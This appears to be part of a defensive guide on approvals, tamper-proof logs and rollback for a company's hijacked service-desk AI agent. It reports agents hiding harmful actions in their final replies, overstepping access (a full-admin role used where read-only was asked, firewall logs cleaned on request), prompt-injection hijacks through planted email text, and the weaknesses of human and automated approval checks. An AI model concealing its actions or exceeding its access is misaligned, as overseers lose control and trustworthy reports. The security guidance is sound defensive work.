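Some useful actions stay risky however carefully the company writes its rules. The service-desk agent has to answer suppliers, and no rule can list every sentence it may send them. A few new starters need a role that their department doesn't normally get, and sometimes a team needs a bigger server than the template allows. The company needs a person to approve these actions, a log that can reveal a hijack afterwards, and a practised way to undo what the hijacked agent did.

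### Which actions deserve a person's time

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, recommends human approval for high-stakes actions. Its examples, as quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, are "system resets, network egress or deletion of critical records". Australia's Digital Transformation Agency asks government bodies to let people intervene in irreversible or high-risk actions.

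Taken literally, "network egress" covers every email that leaves the company. If the agent makes 1,200 calls a day and three-quarters of them change something, a rule that broad could produce up to 900 approval requests a day. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues found that people took a median of 33 seconds to judge a request on the clearest screen they tested (*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, 2026). At that speed, 900 requests would take more than eight hours.

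A better approval list contains only actions that grant authority, reach outsiders or cost a lot, and that no written rule can settle. At the example company, the daily list might be two unusual role assignments, eight emails to outsiders that depart from the fixed wording, and one server outside the template. Reviewing these eleven requests takes about six minutes. Administrator roles stay off the list because the agent still has no permission to assign them.

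HR already approves each record before the agent can use it to create an account. The per-call check couldn't establish whether a manager wanted the account, but the company could ask the manager named in the HR record. With five accounts a day and 150 managers, each manager would get a question roughly once every 30 working days, about someone they had just hired.

The six agencies also say that organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which would rule out creating accounts even with approval. This is a sensible default for a company that hasn't limited its agent's permissions, but it doesn't fit well with the same document's advice on approving high-stakes actions, which would be unnecessary if agents never took such actions.

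### How people treat permission prompts

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. Most of the commands are probably safe, so the high rate doesn't prove that users are careless. They also reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them.

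Anthropic also paid for a test in which 1,053 professional testers took part in coding sessions, and the software replaced one approval prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated check, a model that judges each command, blocked 89% of the same commands.

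The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose than a real developer, and Anthropic was making the case for its automated check. Reviewers were more alert in other experiments. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task. Those who had to approve or reject each action individually blocked about 60% of the seven. Participants in Hossain and colleagues' study refused 45% of harmful requests when shown a plain prompt.

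Much of the gap may come from how often the requests were harmful. Half were harmful in Hossain and colleagues' study and seven in 18 in Yan's, while Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a whole session. Yan's plain-language descriptions of each action may also have contributed. A service desk's approvers would see a bad request far less often than anyone in these studies, so Anthropic's figure is probably the best guide when prompts are frequent.

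Choosing to be asked before an agent acts doesn't make people stricter about what they approve. Another group in Yan's study set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the out-of-bounds actions they were asked about. No attacker was involved, and some of those actions looked helpful, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight. A hijacker would presumably try to make a request look helpful too.

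Software practitioners reported similar habits in *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 115 of them. Just under half said they read requests carefully, a fifth said they approved by default, and a third said they had become less careful over time. These answers are self-reported, so their actual habits are probably worse. But 77% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain privileges.

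Inattentive review can let agents do damage. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that failures in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files.

If approvers catch 13.6% of hijacked requests, approval cuts the expected loss by 13.6%. In the earlier example, removing the role tool cut it by a factor of 10,000. Adding approval is therefore a poor reason to restore a permission that was removed from the agent. None of these studies tested a manager who gets one question a month about a person they hired. Such a manager should do much better, but any estimate of how much would be a guess.

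An automated check can screen the frequent calls so that people see only the rare ones. Inside Anthropic, the company's check stopped an action that resembles the service desk's worst case. Claude had been asked to set up read-only billing access and tried to use a role with full administrative control. The check isn't good enough to replace people, though. An earlier version missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped, and Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes production changes themselves.

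### What makes an approval worth having

The approver should be someone other than the person whose ticket started the task, and should know enough to notice a strange request. Someone responsible for the finance team should approve a finance role, and whoever deals with a supplier should approve an email to that supplier. Approval has failed in practice when it did not have to come from an independent person.

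Approval decisions also need a separate channel from chat. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer's prototype that sent sensitive actions to Slack for human review. Chat is a good way to alert an approver, but the service-desk agent can post in the company's chat, so the approver should decide on a separate page, after signing in with their own account and a second sign-in step. The agent should have no permission to write to that page or to the place where the page stores decisions.

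What the page shows makes a large difference. Hossain and colleagues gave four groups of 20 people the same kinds of request on different screens:

| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact tool and arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those, the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
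| The same facts, with their combined effect in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

In one scenario, a user tells the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a report and, several steps later, asks to send that report to the auditor. The tool, file name and recipient all look fine. The last screen in the table shows that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows, so the reviewer doesn't have to work this out from the log.

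The groups were small, so the difference between the last two screens could be chance, but the benefit of showing more than a short description is clearer. Reviewers with the best screen still approved a quarter of the harmful requests, and that screen didn't help with violations that depended on a chain of steps.

For an unusual role at the example company, the page might look like this:

```
Action:     give the new analyst the role "Supplier payments"
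Effect:     the analyst can pay suppliers up to 5,000 at a time
Asked by:   the finance manager, in a ticket filed on Thursday
Also read:  an outside email, pasted into the ticket
Undo:       the role, yes; payments made meanwhile, perhaps not
```

Software outside the model should fill in these lines from its own records, because a hijacked agent could describe the request misleadingly. The last line follows Salerno and colleagues' recommendation that permission requests make clear whether an action can be undone.

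An approval should cover only the arguments shown on the approval page and lapse if any of them changes. If nobody answers, the action should not happen. Salerno and colleagues also recommend letting people refuse either a single action or a whole approach. Without that option, an agent refused one payments role might request another.

### What the log has to record

An agent's own report is an unreliable way to detect a hijack. In the competition that tested whether hijacked agents would hide what they had done, Gemini 2.5 Pro's final reply counted as concealment under the competition's rules about 53% of the time when it took the harmful action, and Claude Opus 4.5's did about 24% of the time. Dziemian and colleagues add that the full history of an agent's tool calls is usually too long and complex for a user to inspect.

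A useful log has six entries for every call. Here they are for the finance manager's request and for the earlier hijack by a new warehouse worker, which passed the first version of the per-call check:

| Entry | Ordinary request | Hijacked request |
|---|---|---|
| Person who asked | The finance manager, signed in | A future warehouse worker, by email |
| Agent | Service-desk agent | Service-desk agent |
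| Text it had read | The manager's ticket | An email with planted text about access to Finance |
| Tool | Create account | Create account |
| Arguments | The analyst's name and record, Finance group | The worker's name and record, Finance group |
| Result | Account created | Account created |

The identity provider would normally record only the last three entries and the agent's name. Both calls would then appear as the service-desk agent adding a real new starter to Finance. A reviewer could tell them apart only by knowing who asked and what the agent had read. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe the same problem in a scenario about a procurement agent. The agent acts under a trusted identity, so its logs look legitimate and delay detection.

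The log should keep the text exactly as the agent read it, since someone may edit the ticket or web page later. It should also record who wrote each piece and who, if anyone, approved the call. If the text averages 50 kilobytes a ticket, a year's worth takes less than four gigabytes. Privacy is a bigger problem than storage. The log will contain whatever employees put in their tickets, so the company has to restrict who can read it.

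The agent must not be able to change the log. In another of the agencies' scenarios, an insider asks an agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent does both because its permissions allow it. The program that runs each call should write the log entry to storage that the agent cannot write to.

Missing log entries make hijacks harder to find. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that compares a proposed action with the record of earlier steps. It detected 86% of violations that depended on those steps when the record was complete, but only 64% when parts were missing. A company also has to keep the log long enough. Meta discovered its account takeovers about 44 days after they began, so a log kept for 30 days would have lost the first two weeks.

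Nobody will read 1,200 log entries a day. AppOmni suggests comparing the original task with the tools the agent used, and a program can do much of this comparison. For example, if the ticket is about a broken printer but the agent created an account, someone should review what happened.

### Stopping the agent and undoing its changes

Once the company suspects a hijack, it should work in this order:

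1. **Stop the agent.** Staff also stop its queued jobs and any other agents it has started, and they keep its memory and logs as evidence.
2. **Revoke its tokens.** Someone then checks that the old tokens no longer work, since Cline's developers revoked the wrong one.
3. **List everything it created or changed.** The list should come from the log and from the records of each connected system. It covers accounts, roles, tickets, messages, servers and entries in the agent's memory, along with anything the new accounts did.
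4. **Disable new accounts and roles.** Disabling is better than deleting because it keeps the evidence, and some of the accounts will belong to real new starters. Staff should also end any open sessions, because an intruder may still be signed in.
5. **Reverse the other changes.** Staff restore each old value unless somebody has legitimately changed it since.
6. **Warn the recipients.** Everyone who received a message from the agent needs to know which ones to ignore and whether to undo anything they did in response.

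Stopping the agent comes first because a list of its actions is out of date as soon as it makes another call. Revoking its tokens comes next because an attacker may have copied one. If the log is poor and the list takes hours to compile, staff should disable each suspicious account as they find it.

The last step sometimes can't wait. If the agent has just asked the twelve administrators to approve a sign-in, a second person should warn them immediately, by phone or from an account the agent can't use.

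Before restarting the agent, staff have to remove the planted text from the ticket, the knowledge base and the agent's memory. Otherwise the agent may read it and be hijacked again. The agencies recommend testing the response in advance. A rehearsal with test accounts would show whether staff can find and revoke every token, and how long the response takes.

### Finding the hijack after an hour, a day or a week

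Suppose a hijacker takes control of the account tool, which can create at most ten accounts a day, and the company chose the worse design, in which first passwords go back to the agent. The hijacker can then sign in to every account the tool creates. The hijacker creates all ten at the start of each eight-hour working day.

Staff need ten minutes to check each account with HR and disable it. They then need one minute of review for each hour the account was open. All these figures are invented, and they don't account for nights and weekends.

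| Found after | Accounts created, at most | Account-hours to review | Tickets to check | Staff time for the accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | 10 | 10 | 38 | About 2 hours |
| One working day | 10 | 80 | 300 | 3 hours |
| One working week | 50 | 1,200 | 1,500 | 28 hours |

The limit keeps the number of accounts at ten throughout the first day. After a week there are five times as many accounts as after a day, but 15 times as many account-hours to review, because the first accounts have been open all week. None of these estimates would apply to an administrator account.

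A hijacker who used all ten accounts every day would probably be caught within a week, because genuine new starters would be left without accounts and somebody would complain. A more patient hijacker might create one extra account a day. After a working week, there would be five extra accounts among about 25 genuine ones, each matching an approved HR record. Reviewing those five would take about three hours, but staff would first have to notice that something was wrong.

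A program can use the start dates in HR records to list every account that someone has signed in to before its owner's first day, which should rarely happen. Running it each morning takes almost no staff time and could cut the delay in finding a hijack from a week to a day. Checking five new accounts by hand each working day, at a minute each, would take about 21 hours a year. Finding the greedy hijack after a day instead of a week saves about 25 hours, so the manual check saves staff time overall only if such a hijack happens nearly every year.

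Quick discovery does less for confidential files, which a hijacker with one ordinary staff account could copy within the first hour.
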